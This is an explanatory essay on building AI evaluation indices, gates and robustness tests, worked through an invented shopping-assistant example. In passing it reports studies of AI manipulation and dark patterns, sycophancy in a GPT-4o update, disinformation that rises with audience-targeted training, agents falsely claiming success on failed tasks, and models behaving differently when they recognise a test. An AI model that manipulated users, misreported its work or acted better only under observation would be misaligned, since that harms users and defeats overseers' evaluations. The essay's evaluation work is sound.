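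The hardest problem to detect is a helpfulness score that rewards manipulation. If flattery and false confidence raise that score, the same behaviour lowers A's result on one metric and raises it on another. The company can start by comparing the helpfulness of flagged and unflagged conversations. Even if the judge gave all 120 of A's flagged conversations a perfect 100, the other 880 would still average 90.9, far above B's 78. The flagged conversations therefore can't explain A's lead in helpfulness. Either A is more helpful, or the judge rewards a style that is found in all of A's conversations and that the manipulation flag doesn't cover. People would have to grade unflagged conversations from both versions against the catalogue to find out which.

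### Models trained to win over an audience

Experimental evidence suggests that appeal and deception can rise together. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

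For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the messages that the majority preferred. The other method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

Each trained model then competed against its original version for the simulated audience's votes. GPT-4o separately checked the messages for harmful content, such as claims the source didn't support. The results below are for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests.

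| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

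Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts also increased for both models. The only harm that decreased was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell under both training methods.

The evidence is stronger for disinformation in posts than for misrepresentation in sales pitches. The number of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's misrepresentations in sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27. Qwen's also rose slightly, although its pitches had hardly become more convincing. The abstract makes the sales result look stronger by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% comes from the simpler training method, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback and is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%.

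The gain in appeal wasn't limited to simulated customers. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales text 56.2% of the time.

Qwen's social media training would have looked like a success under a blended score. Its win rate rose from 50% to 57.5%, while its share of posts without disinformation fell from 98.3% to 95.2%. The average of the two rose by 2.2 points, even though the share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled.

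### What users' approval leaves out

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, so weighting the existing metrics differently would not have solved the problem.

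Blending may also have contributed to the problem during training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The shopping company could cause a similar shift by adding a customer rating to its index as a fifth equal metric. The combined weight of the two harms would then fall from 50% to 40%, although nobody had decided that they mattered less.

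Customers may also approve of an assistant because they haven't noticed it steering them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, a manipulative tactic such as flattery or favouring one brand, on 10 of its 28 turns. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious. Some groups got a briefing beforehand or warnings during the conversation, and a control group got neither.

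The control group followed 71.7% of the steered choices but flagged only 3.7% of the manipulative messages. Across all five groups, 120 of the 150 participants never flagged one. In one task, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with only 13% of a group that saw warnings they could dismiss. That group followed 53.7% of the steered choices overall but still flagged very few messages.

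The manipulation probably didn't cause all of the choices in the control group. People may have accepted some of the suggestions without the tactics, and the study had no group to test this. It also recorded flags, not satisfaction ratings, and clicking a flag takes effort. But even the groups that had read definitions of the tactics beforehand flagged only about 10% of the manipulative messages, and satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reflect manipulation that so few people notice. Nearly all of A's flagged conversations ended with the right order, so many of those shoppers might well rate the assistant highly.

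### Attempts to manipulate and their effects

If users' ratings don't reveal manipulation, an evaluator can look for it in what the assistant writes, or in what people believe and do afterwards. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did both in a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation much as the shopping company does, and use "rational persuasion" to mean legitimate influence through facts and sound reasons.

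The study consisted of nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one option. For half of these, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it was instructed to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

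Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulation attempts with an LLM judge that looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They applied it only to the public policy conversations, where they had validated it. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

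The additional cues had no clear effect on people's views about policy. Both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but the difference between the two versions wasn't significant. In finance, the instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening existing views, and in health they made it better at reversing them. The effects were largest in finance and smallest in health.

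Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number they tested, so the results don't establish which tactics work. But they show why counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring their effects.

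Measuring only effects would miss every failed attempt, and Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect people's ability to decide for themselves. It would also count people who changed their minds for good reasons as manipulated. The judge's flag for the shopping assistant measures attempts. To measure effects, the company could randomly assign shoppers to A or to a neutral product list, and compare how many extras they buy and how many goods they return. The report should keep the two results in separate columns, because an update could halve the number of attempts and make the remaining ones more effective.

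Even a score that covers only manipulation can combine too much. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each hold 1,000 short conversations with a simulated user. A judge rated 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 in each conversation, and Yue and colleagues added up the ratings. They also measured the user's resistance on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional point of fabrication was associated with a 0.108 drop in resistance, compared with 0.033 for sycophantic feedback. The total gives points for both strategies equal weight, but sycophantic feedback influences it far more because it is much more common.

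In its favour, the total score correlated more strongly with resistance (−0.89) than any single strategy did (−0.81 for the strongest). But GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, so people might react differently to the same strategies.

### When a low score means a refusal

Some tests score how well a model persuades someone when instructed to. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of this kind and ran them on the same 15 models. Some of the tests involve ordinary persuasion, such as making a text more convincing, and others involve manipulation, such as playing a con artist who talks someone into donating money.

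The eight tests that gave reliable results ranked the models' persuasiveness very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 between pairs of tests. Rankings from the five tests of rational persuasion were moderately correlated with each other (0.56). Rankings from the three manipulation tests had almost no correlation with each other (0.03) or with the rational persuasion rankings (0.06). With so few tests, this split is only suggestive, and it wasn't significant after correction for the number of groupings that Dementaviciute and colleagues tried.

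Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five rational persuasion tests and was in the bottom two in all three manipulation tests. It refused to play at all in one of the manipulation tests, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero in their main analysis. When they left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose to 0.34.

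Models can also refuse indirectly. In a test that asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It therefore scored low on this test because it often declined to argue for the claim, not because it argued poorly.

A single persuasion score mixes these two things, and if it covers both kinds of test, it also mixes a useful skill with a dangerous one. A developer who wants to know how much damage a model could do if misused needs a measure of ability that excludes refusals. The shopping company wants to know how often its assistant manipulates people without being asked. None of the nine tests measures that, because all of them instruct the model to persuade.

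### Overall scores in Anthropic's system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, have to summarize many such measures. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives an overall result for misaligned behaviour, based on an automated audit of how the model acts in test scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this measure than the earlier Opus 5.

The card separately reports a test of influence campaigns, run on a "helpful-only" variant of the model that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because its targets were simulated people.

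It makes sense to keep these results apart, because the audit measures what the model tends to do and the influence test measures what it could do if it didn't refuse. Averaging the two would let good behaviour in ordinary use offset a dangerous ability. Another Anthropic card also has separate headings for overall harmful behaviour and for misleading users.

Component scores help readers interpret an overall score. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. The model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception. The first score is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. A reader would need its exact definition to work out how much a rise in deception would change it, but can see from the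 separate scores whether deception has risen.

Mean scores this close to the minimum can also hide rare failures. If one transcript in a hundred scored 10 and all the others scored 1, the mean would be 1.09.

The card for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keeps the same division. Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers influence campaigns and the behavioural audit in separate sections. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a judge found internal signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. According to cheema, the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they recognize a test, an improvement in any audit score could partly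 reflect better recognition, even when component scores are reported separately.

### Legitimate persuasion and harmless blends

An assistant can influence people more without manipulating them more. If a shopper is about to buy a cheap printer that needs expensive ink, the assistant can help by showing them the running costs and suggesting another model. That is rational persuasion, and a helpfulness score should reward it. A company that penalised all influence would get an assistant that agreed with whatever the shopper said first, which is close to the fault that OpenAI had to correct.

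A judge may also mistake friendliness for manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to detect dark patterns, and its instructions counted any claim to have feelings, such as "I wish I could be there", as a dark pattern. The model flagged about a quarter of the turns scripted to be harmless. In a sample of such turns, two human coders each found a dark pattern in only 2%. Before the study, they had tested nine models, and the least accurate flagged 54 of 60 harmless turns. Warm phrases may not have caused all of these false alarms, but a friendly version of the shopping assistant could trigger the same kind of error.

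Capability and manipulation do not always rise together. Among the models that Yue and colleagues tested, five had especially high ratings for general ability. Four of them also had the highest manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, did not. In El and Zou's experiment, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. An average of those two metrics would rightly have risen, but it would not have shown that the share of posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose from 1.0% to 1.4%.

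A blend is harmless when one version is at least as good as the other on every metric and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights then ranks that version higher, so the choice of weights can't conceal a loss. This requires metrics that cover every harm that matters, and the metrics used for GPT-4o did not. It also requires measurements precise enough to rule out a real decline on any metric, and a judge whose error rates are similar for both versions.

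If some metrics improve while others get worse, a blend can still be a fair summary, but only under stricter conditions. The company has to state the trade-off in plain units, such as flagged conversations per extra correct order, and accept that ratio across the whole range of likely results. The flagged conversations have to be similarly serious, because the average counts them equally. The helpfulness score must not reward the manipulation. If the company wouldn't accept a failure however much the other metrics improved, it needs a gate for that failure.

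No pair of the shopping assistant's versions meets the simpler condition, so the company can blend their scores only under the stricter ones.

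## Gates: failures that other scores cannot make up for

A company that accepts no trade-off on manipulation needs a gate, which can apply to each output or to the system as a whole. An output-level gate gives a conversation a score of zero if it contains a violation, however well the rest went. A system-level gate sets a limit on the rate of violations and disqualifies any version that exceeds it.

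### Gating conversations and gating versions

For the shopping assistant, an output-level gate could count a conversation as a success only if the order was right and the judge did not flag the conversation. A then has 840 − 110 = 730 successes, B has 790 − 25 = 765, and C has 740 − 8 = 732. A system-level gate could exclude any version whose manipulation rate is above 5% after correction for the judge's errors. The 5% limit is invented, like the other figures.

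| Version | Task success | Success without a flag | Corrected manipulation rate | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 73.0% | 12.8% (9.8% to 15.8%) | Fails |
| B | 79.0% | 76.5% | 1.3% (0% to 3.3%) | Passes |
| C | 74.0% | 73.2% | 0% (0% to 0.5%) | Passes |

Version A ranks first in the plain average but last under the output-level gate, and the system-level gate excludes it. The company can then choose between B and C on their other scores.

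B leads A by 3.5 points in gated success, but the margin of error is about ±3.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The judge's mistakes also affect the gated figures. If the judge's error rates are the same for successful conversations as for the rest, about 16 of B's 25 flagged successes are false alarms, and the corrected figures would be 72.1% for A, 77.8% for B and 74.0% for C.

The company could add a second gate for false claims. Nobody has counted how many of A's 730 remaining successes contain one, but the program found false claims in only 90 of A's conversations and 10 of B's. With both gates, A would score between 64.0% and 73.0% and B between 75.5% and 76.5%, so B would stay ahead in every case.

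An output-level gate still allows trade-offs between conversations, because an extra clean success makes up for an extra flagged conversation. An assistant that placed every order correctly but manipulated 20% of its shoppers would score 80% and beat B. Only a system-level gate rules that out. But a system-level gate gives no credit for improvement below the limit, so a version gains nothing by reducing flagged conversations from 4% to 1%. It makes sense to use both, with the limit used to determine which versions are eligible and gated success used to rank them.

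The company may want a limit of zero for the most serious failures, such as pressing a shopper who has mentioned debts to buy on credit, but no test can confirm a rate of zero. If people read 1,000 random conversations and find no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations). A workable rule is "no case in 1,000 random conversations", with the number of conversations stated in the report.

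### Zero for a violation

The office tasks in AutomationBench-AA come from AutomationBench, a benchmark by the software company Zapier. In one example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent must mark a sales deal as won and notify two teams. A program checks six assertions about the final state. Three cover the deal's status and the two required e-mails, and the other three require that no notice went to three wrong addresses. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, explain that such negative assertions stop an agent from e-mailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right people.

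Zapier's official score gives credit only if every assertion holds. For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis divides the assertions into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores 0 on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completes. In the sales example, an agent that marks the deal correctly but notifies only one of the two teams would score 67%. An agent that completes all three objectives but also notifies a wrong address would score 0.

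The gate lowers scores substantially. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 48.6%, although it had completed 73% of the objectives. Every model broke guardrails, averaging between 0.46 and 1.26 violations per task. These averages don't show the share of tasks that scored zero, because an agent can break several guardrails in one task.

Shepard and Salimans used programs for all the checking because they wanted reproducible scores that depend as little as possible on one model's opinion of another. An agent's own report of whether it succeeded would be a particularly poor basis for a gate, because in their tests three leading models declared success in 72%, 84% and 91% of the tasks they failed.

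Some gates need a judge because a program can't check everything that matters. FrontierCode 2.0 asks agents to change real open-source software and grades their changes with tests and a rubric that an LLM judge applies. Some criteria are blocking. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version of the benchmark, defines these as problems that a project's maintainer would consider a hard stop in code review. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check or if the agent looked up the solution. Other attempts get a weighted score across the rubric, so a minor flaw lowers the score by only a few points.

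Cognition reported both this score and the pass rate, the share of solutions that cleared every blocking check. If all attempts count equally, dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average quality of the solutions that passed. For example, a score of 40% with a pass rate of 50% means the passing solutions had an average quality of 80%. If the pass rate were 40% instead, fewer solutions would have passed, but their average quality would be 100%.

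Version 1.1 of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA compares every document with its sources and scores the task zero if there is a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't affect the headline score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the gate exists because studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a main factor in which documents lawyers preferred.

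| Model (maximum effort) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Of these four models, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but has the lowest gated score. Averaging the first two columns could easily have hidden its hallucinations, because the documents containing them would have gained points for thoroughness.

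The gate may affect how models rank. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which uses Harvey's private tasks without the hallucination gate, Muse Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Muse Wonder Full in Artificial Analysis' table. The leaderboards also use different judges and software, so the gate may not explain the whole reversal.

### No score for a violation

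Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, leave failed outputs out of the ranking instead of giving them zero. ADMITBench evaluates advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or that it has no authority to propose. Each piece of advice therefore has to pass five gates:

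1. The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The advice addresses the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

Fixed rules and simulations decide all five gates, though engineers have to write the rules. Advice that fails any gate gets no score. The rest gets a weighted score, with 80% for the quality of the evidence, reasoning, action and consequences and 20% for usefulness compared with other admissible actions. The first release covers two plant settings and includes no comparison of models, so it's too early to say how well the method works in practice.

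Leaving failures out makes sense when an operator has to choose between possible actions, because an inadmissible one should not be on the list. It can be misleading when someone compares systems by their averages. If the shopping company dropped flagged conversations instead of giving them zero, the success rates would be:

- A: 730 of 880, or 83.0%
- B: 765 of 970, or 78.9%
- C: 732 of 990, or 73.9%

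A is back in first place because its 120 flagged conversations no longer count against it. Misra and colleagues recommend publishing every gate's results and treating the weighted score as secondary, which would reveal the missing conversations.

### All-pass and mean-pass scores

Some benchmarks treat every criterion in a rubric as a gate. Their headline figure is the all-pass rate, the share of outputs that meet every criterion. A mean-pass score uses the same verdicts but gives partial credit. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, define both for a test of 100 questions about long professional documents. If an output has K criteria, and g is 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each one it misses, the definitions amount to:

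mean-pass score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

all-pass score = g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K

In a medical example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to identify which subtypes of a connective-tissue disorder are associated with mutations in a certain gene. It met 10 of the 11 criteria but wrongly listed a related condition as a separate subtype. Its mean-pass score, the share of criteria met, was 90.9%, while its all-pass score was 0 because it missed one criterion. The benchmark averages each score over all outputs.

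The gap between the average share of criteria met and the share of tasks meeting every criterion grows with the length of the rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on 1,235 tasks from Harvey's public legal benchmark, with a median of 56 criteria per task. Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 16.9% of tasks.

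If Mythos 5 had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 56 only 0.9% of the time, and all 23 on the shortest rubric only 14.7% of the time. Its actual rate of meeting every criterion is higher, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Readers need both that rate and the per-criterion rate to see this.

All-pass rates also separate strong models more clearly than the share of criteria met. In the results from Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6%, but they completed 27.1% and 16.3% of tasks, respectively. The two measures can also rank models differently. Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max (95.5% versus 95.7%) but completed more tasks (25.0% versus 21.3%).

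Garre and colleagues rank models by all-pass rate because they want to know what a user can count on a model to get right every time. Shepard and Salimans similarly argue that businesses don't want partially completed workflows. This is a good reason to use the all-pass rate when a single error makes the output useless, but a weaker one when the rubric mixes essential and minor points, because missing even a minor point fails the whole task.

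Strict scores can also hide progress. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model, uses the strict pass rate on AutomationBench as its headline score but also reports the average partial credit, because the strict rate doesn't show most of the movement between checkpoints (versions saved during training). For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis uses the all-pass rate as the headline score and the mean-pass score for results by profession. With only about ten tasks per profession, an all-pass rate would be very coarse.

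A low all-pass rate may also be due to how the testers chose the tasks. The best model in the GDP.pdf paper had an all-pass rate of 30.7%, but Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it. They caution that the rates don't describe professional document work in general. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses the same strict measure for spreadsheets, where the best model passed 38.3% of attempts and the median was 19.3%.

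### Errors add up across checks

Any check can wrongly reject good work, and every additional blocking check adds to the risk. Suppose an evaluation has 20 blocking checks, each of which wrongly fails 2% of good outputs, and the errors are independent. A perfect output has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing all 20, so the gate rejects 33% of perfect outputs. With 56 checks, it would reject 68%. The same errors would lower a perfect output's mean-pass score only to 98% on average.

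To keep wrong rejections at 5% with 20 checks, each check can wrongly fail at most about 0.26% of good outputs. Few judges are that accurate. The overall rate of wrong rejections is lower if the errors tend to fall on the same outputs, but it can't be lower than the rate for the worst single check.

Faulty criteria do even more damage. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 private tasks. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to complete. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had kept judges from seeing tracked changes in Word documents, so a judge could have failed an agent for correct edits. Before testing, Anthropic chose 16 of the public benchmark's 1,251 tasks to leave out of its own run because of faulty data.

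A gate should therefore have few checks. A program should make each check where possible, and a judge should do so only if people have measured how often it fails good outputs. Less serious criteria can go into a weighted score, as in FrontierCode. For an important decision, a person can also review outputs that fail only one of the gate's checks.

Averaging the verdicts of several judges reduces the effect of one judge's mistake. Harvey LAB-AA scores a task by the share of its three judges that find every criterion met. If one judge wrongly fails a criterion and the other two pass them all, the task still earns two-thirds of the credit.

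### Limits and uncertain rates

A limit turns a small difference into a pass or a fail. Two versions with manipulation rates of 4.9% and 5.1% differ by two conversations in a thousand, but a 5% limit would let the company release only one of them. The limit also gives developers a reason to stop reducing the rate once it is just below 5%.

These problems are tolerable if the company sets the limit before it sees any results and can explain its choice. Once it has seen the results, it could too easily pick a limit that suits a favourite. For example, a limit of 13% would admit A, whose estimated rate is 12.8%, and a limit of 1% would exclude B.

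The uncertainty of the estimate matters too. A version should pass only if its whole interval is below the limit, and fail only if its whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is undecided:

| Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fails | Undecided | Passes |
| 5% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 10% | Undecided | Passes | Passes |

The company also needs to decide in advance what to do with an undecided version. If the harm is serious, the company should probably hold the release until it has better evidence. With a 2% limit, clearing B would take more labelled honest conversations, not just more test conversations.

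### When doing nothing passes the gate

A system can avoid violations most easily by not acting. Suppose the company builds a version D that refers every difficult request to a human. It completes 30% of orders, and the judge never flags it. D passes the 5% limit as easily as C but is far less useful. Its success rate under the output-level gate is only 30%, so ranking the eligible versions by that rate would put it last. A minimum task success rate above 30% would exclude it.

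Partial credit can reward inaction. In Zapier's sales example, three of the six assertions are true at the start, because nobody has sent any e-mails. If the score were the share of true assertions, an agent that did nothing would get 50%. The evaluation in *Occamy-1.0* removes this credit, and AutomationBench-AA avoids it by counting only objectives towards the score.

A gate shouldn't fail a model for declining to act when that is the right choice. Misra and colleagues accept "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. GDP.pdf includes questions whose answers aren't in the document, and a model earns credit only by saying so. In both cases, experts decide beforehand when declining is correct. The shopping company could do the same by including test shoppers whose requests no product in the catalogue can meet.

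### Printing the gated score with its parts

A gated score can be low for different reasons. A and C have almost the same gated success, 73.0% and 73.2%, but A placed 840 correct orders, 110 of which didn't count because they were flagged, while C placed 740, of which 8 were flagged. A's developers need to reduce manipulation, and C's need to complete more orders. The report should print the ungated score and the failure rate beside the gated score.

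For Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis lists the share of criteria met and the number of material hallucinations beside each gated score. It also publishes a near-pass rate, which relaxes the requirement to meet every criterion by accepting documents that miss one or two. A document with a material hallucination still gets zero.

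## Testing whether the ranking survives other choices

Any index depends on choices that another careful person could have made differently. Four tests show how much the shopping assistant's ranking depends on them. The company can vary the weights, drop one metric at a time, change the formula, and resample the test conversations. All four reuse existing scores, so they cost almost nothing. (Changing the judge is also worth testing, but it means regrading every conversation.)

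### Varying the weights

Let w be the combined weight on the two benefit metrics, helpfulness and task success, and 1 − w the combined weight on the two harm metrics. Each pair splits its weight equally. The scores are then:

A = 88.0w + 89.5(1 − w)

B = 78.5w + 98.0(1 − w)

C = 72.0w + 99.0(1 − w)

A and B tie when 9.5w = 8.5(1 − w), which gives w = 0.472. B and C tie when 6.5w = 1 − w, which gives w = 0.133. The leader changes at these two switching points.

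| Weight on benefits (w) | Leader | Extra flagged conversations that ten more correct orders make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.472 | A | More than 8.9 |
| 0.133 to 0.472 | B | 1.5 to 8.9 |
| Below 0.133 | C | Fewer than 1.5 |

A is the better choice for managers who would accept nine more flagged conversations in exchange for ten more correct orders, while B is better for those who would accept only five.

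If all values of w count equally, A leads for 53% of them, B for 34% and C for 13%. These shares are not probabilities that a version is best, and even a little agreement about priorities changes them a lot. For example, if the managers agree only that harms should count at least as much as benefits, w cannot exceed 0.5, and A then leads in about 6% of the remaining range and B in about 68%.

Correcting the judge's flag rates moves the first switching point from 0.472 to 0.507, just above the weight of 0.5 used in a plain average. The report should therefore calculate switching points from the corrected rates and give the one nearest to the chosen weights, in plain units. If the company applies its 5% limit on manipulation, A is excluded, and B ranks above C unless the benefits get very little weight.

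### Sampling weights at random

With four or more separate weights, there are too many combinations to work through by hand, so evaluators draw thousands of random weightings and count how often each system ranks first. According to *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026), this is standard practice in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method for making decisions when people haven't fully stated their preferences.

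The weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. A setting called α controls how uneven the weights tend to be. At α = 1, every set of weights is equally likely, which is like cutting a stick at three random points and using the lengths of the four pieces as the weights for four metrics. Higher values make the weights more equal, and values well below 1 often give a single metric most of the weight.

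With α = 1 and four separate weights, A leads in about 53% of draws, B in 42% and C in 6%. C leads more often when only w varies, because the harms rarely receive nearly all the weight when four weights are drawn at random. The percentages depend on how the weights are drawn, so the report should state the method, including α.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied this test to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scored 4,576 language models on six benchmarks. With 10,000 random weightings at α = 1, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of trials when the weights were nearly equal (α = 10) and in 63% when they were very uneven (α = 0.1). The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so its first place would be a poor guide for choosing a model for mathematics.

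Random weights include many that nobody would choose, so *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) also tried weights designed for particular users. The paper tested 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, and set weights for six stakeholder profiles. For example, the healthcare profile emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety, while the coding assistant profile emphasises secure code and resistance to attacks.

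Among the top 15 models, four different ones led under at least one profile. GPT-5 mini came first with equal weights and in two other profiles, Claude Haiku 4.5 in healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash in customer service, and GPT-4o in research. GPT-4o also came 14th for coding. On average, switching from one profile to another reversed 27% of the pairs of models, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.455. (Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2.)

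Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 random weightings. Across all models, the rankings had an average tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, so about 11% of pairs were reversed. One of the four models that led with equal weights came first in 82% of draws, but eight models came first at least once. The broad tiers are therefore fairly stable, but the order within them changes with the weights. Tau is higher here partly because the models range more widely in strength, and few reasonable weightings would put a very weak model above a very strong one. The results for the leaders alone are more useful for choosing among them.

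### Dropping one metric at a time

The second test removes each metric in turn and averages the other three:

| Metric dropped | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 87.7 | 91.7 | 90.7 | B |
| Task success | 90.3 | 91.3 | 89.3 | B |
| Manipulation flag | 89.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 | A |
| False claims | 88.0 | 84.7 | 81.0 | A |

Dropping either benefit metric puts B first, while dropping either harm metric leaves A first. Part of this effect comes from the weights, because removing one benefit metric cuts the benefits' share of the total weight from a half to a third. The company can keep that share at a half by giving the dropped metric's weight to the other benefit metric. A then stays ahead of B without task success, by 90.75 to 88.0, but B still overtakes A without helpfulness, by 88.5 to 86.75. A's lead therefore depends on the unchecked helpfulness score.

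Dropping all the metrics from one scorer also helps test the ranking. B leads A by 89.0 to 87.5 without the judge's two metrics, but A leads by 90.0 to 87.5 without the program's two. The report can list each removal with the new leader and any other pairs that change places.

These results don't show whether A or B is better. More conversations would make each rate more precise, but the ranking would still depend on the company's value judgement about manipulation.

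Dropping metrics can also reveal redundancy. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between two Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), so an equal-weight average counts nearly the same signal twice.

Sha and Zhao measure redundancy in a set of benchmarks by calculating its effective dimensionality. They split the variation in scores into independent patterns, square each pattern's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum. The result is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation, and 6 if six patterns contribute equally. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks it was 1.7, because a single pattern explained about 76% of the variation. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the result by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of instruction following, changed it by 0.30.

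Even so, removing MMLU-Pro from the average changed the leader, and the previous leader fell to fourth. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. With thousands of models on the list, many probably had nearly equal averages, so a small change in the index could move a model many places.

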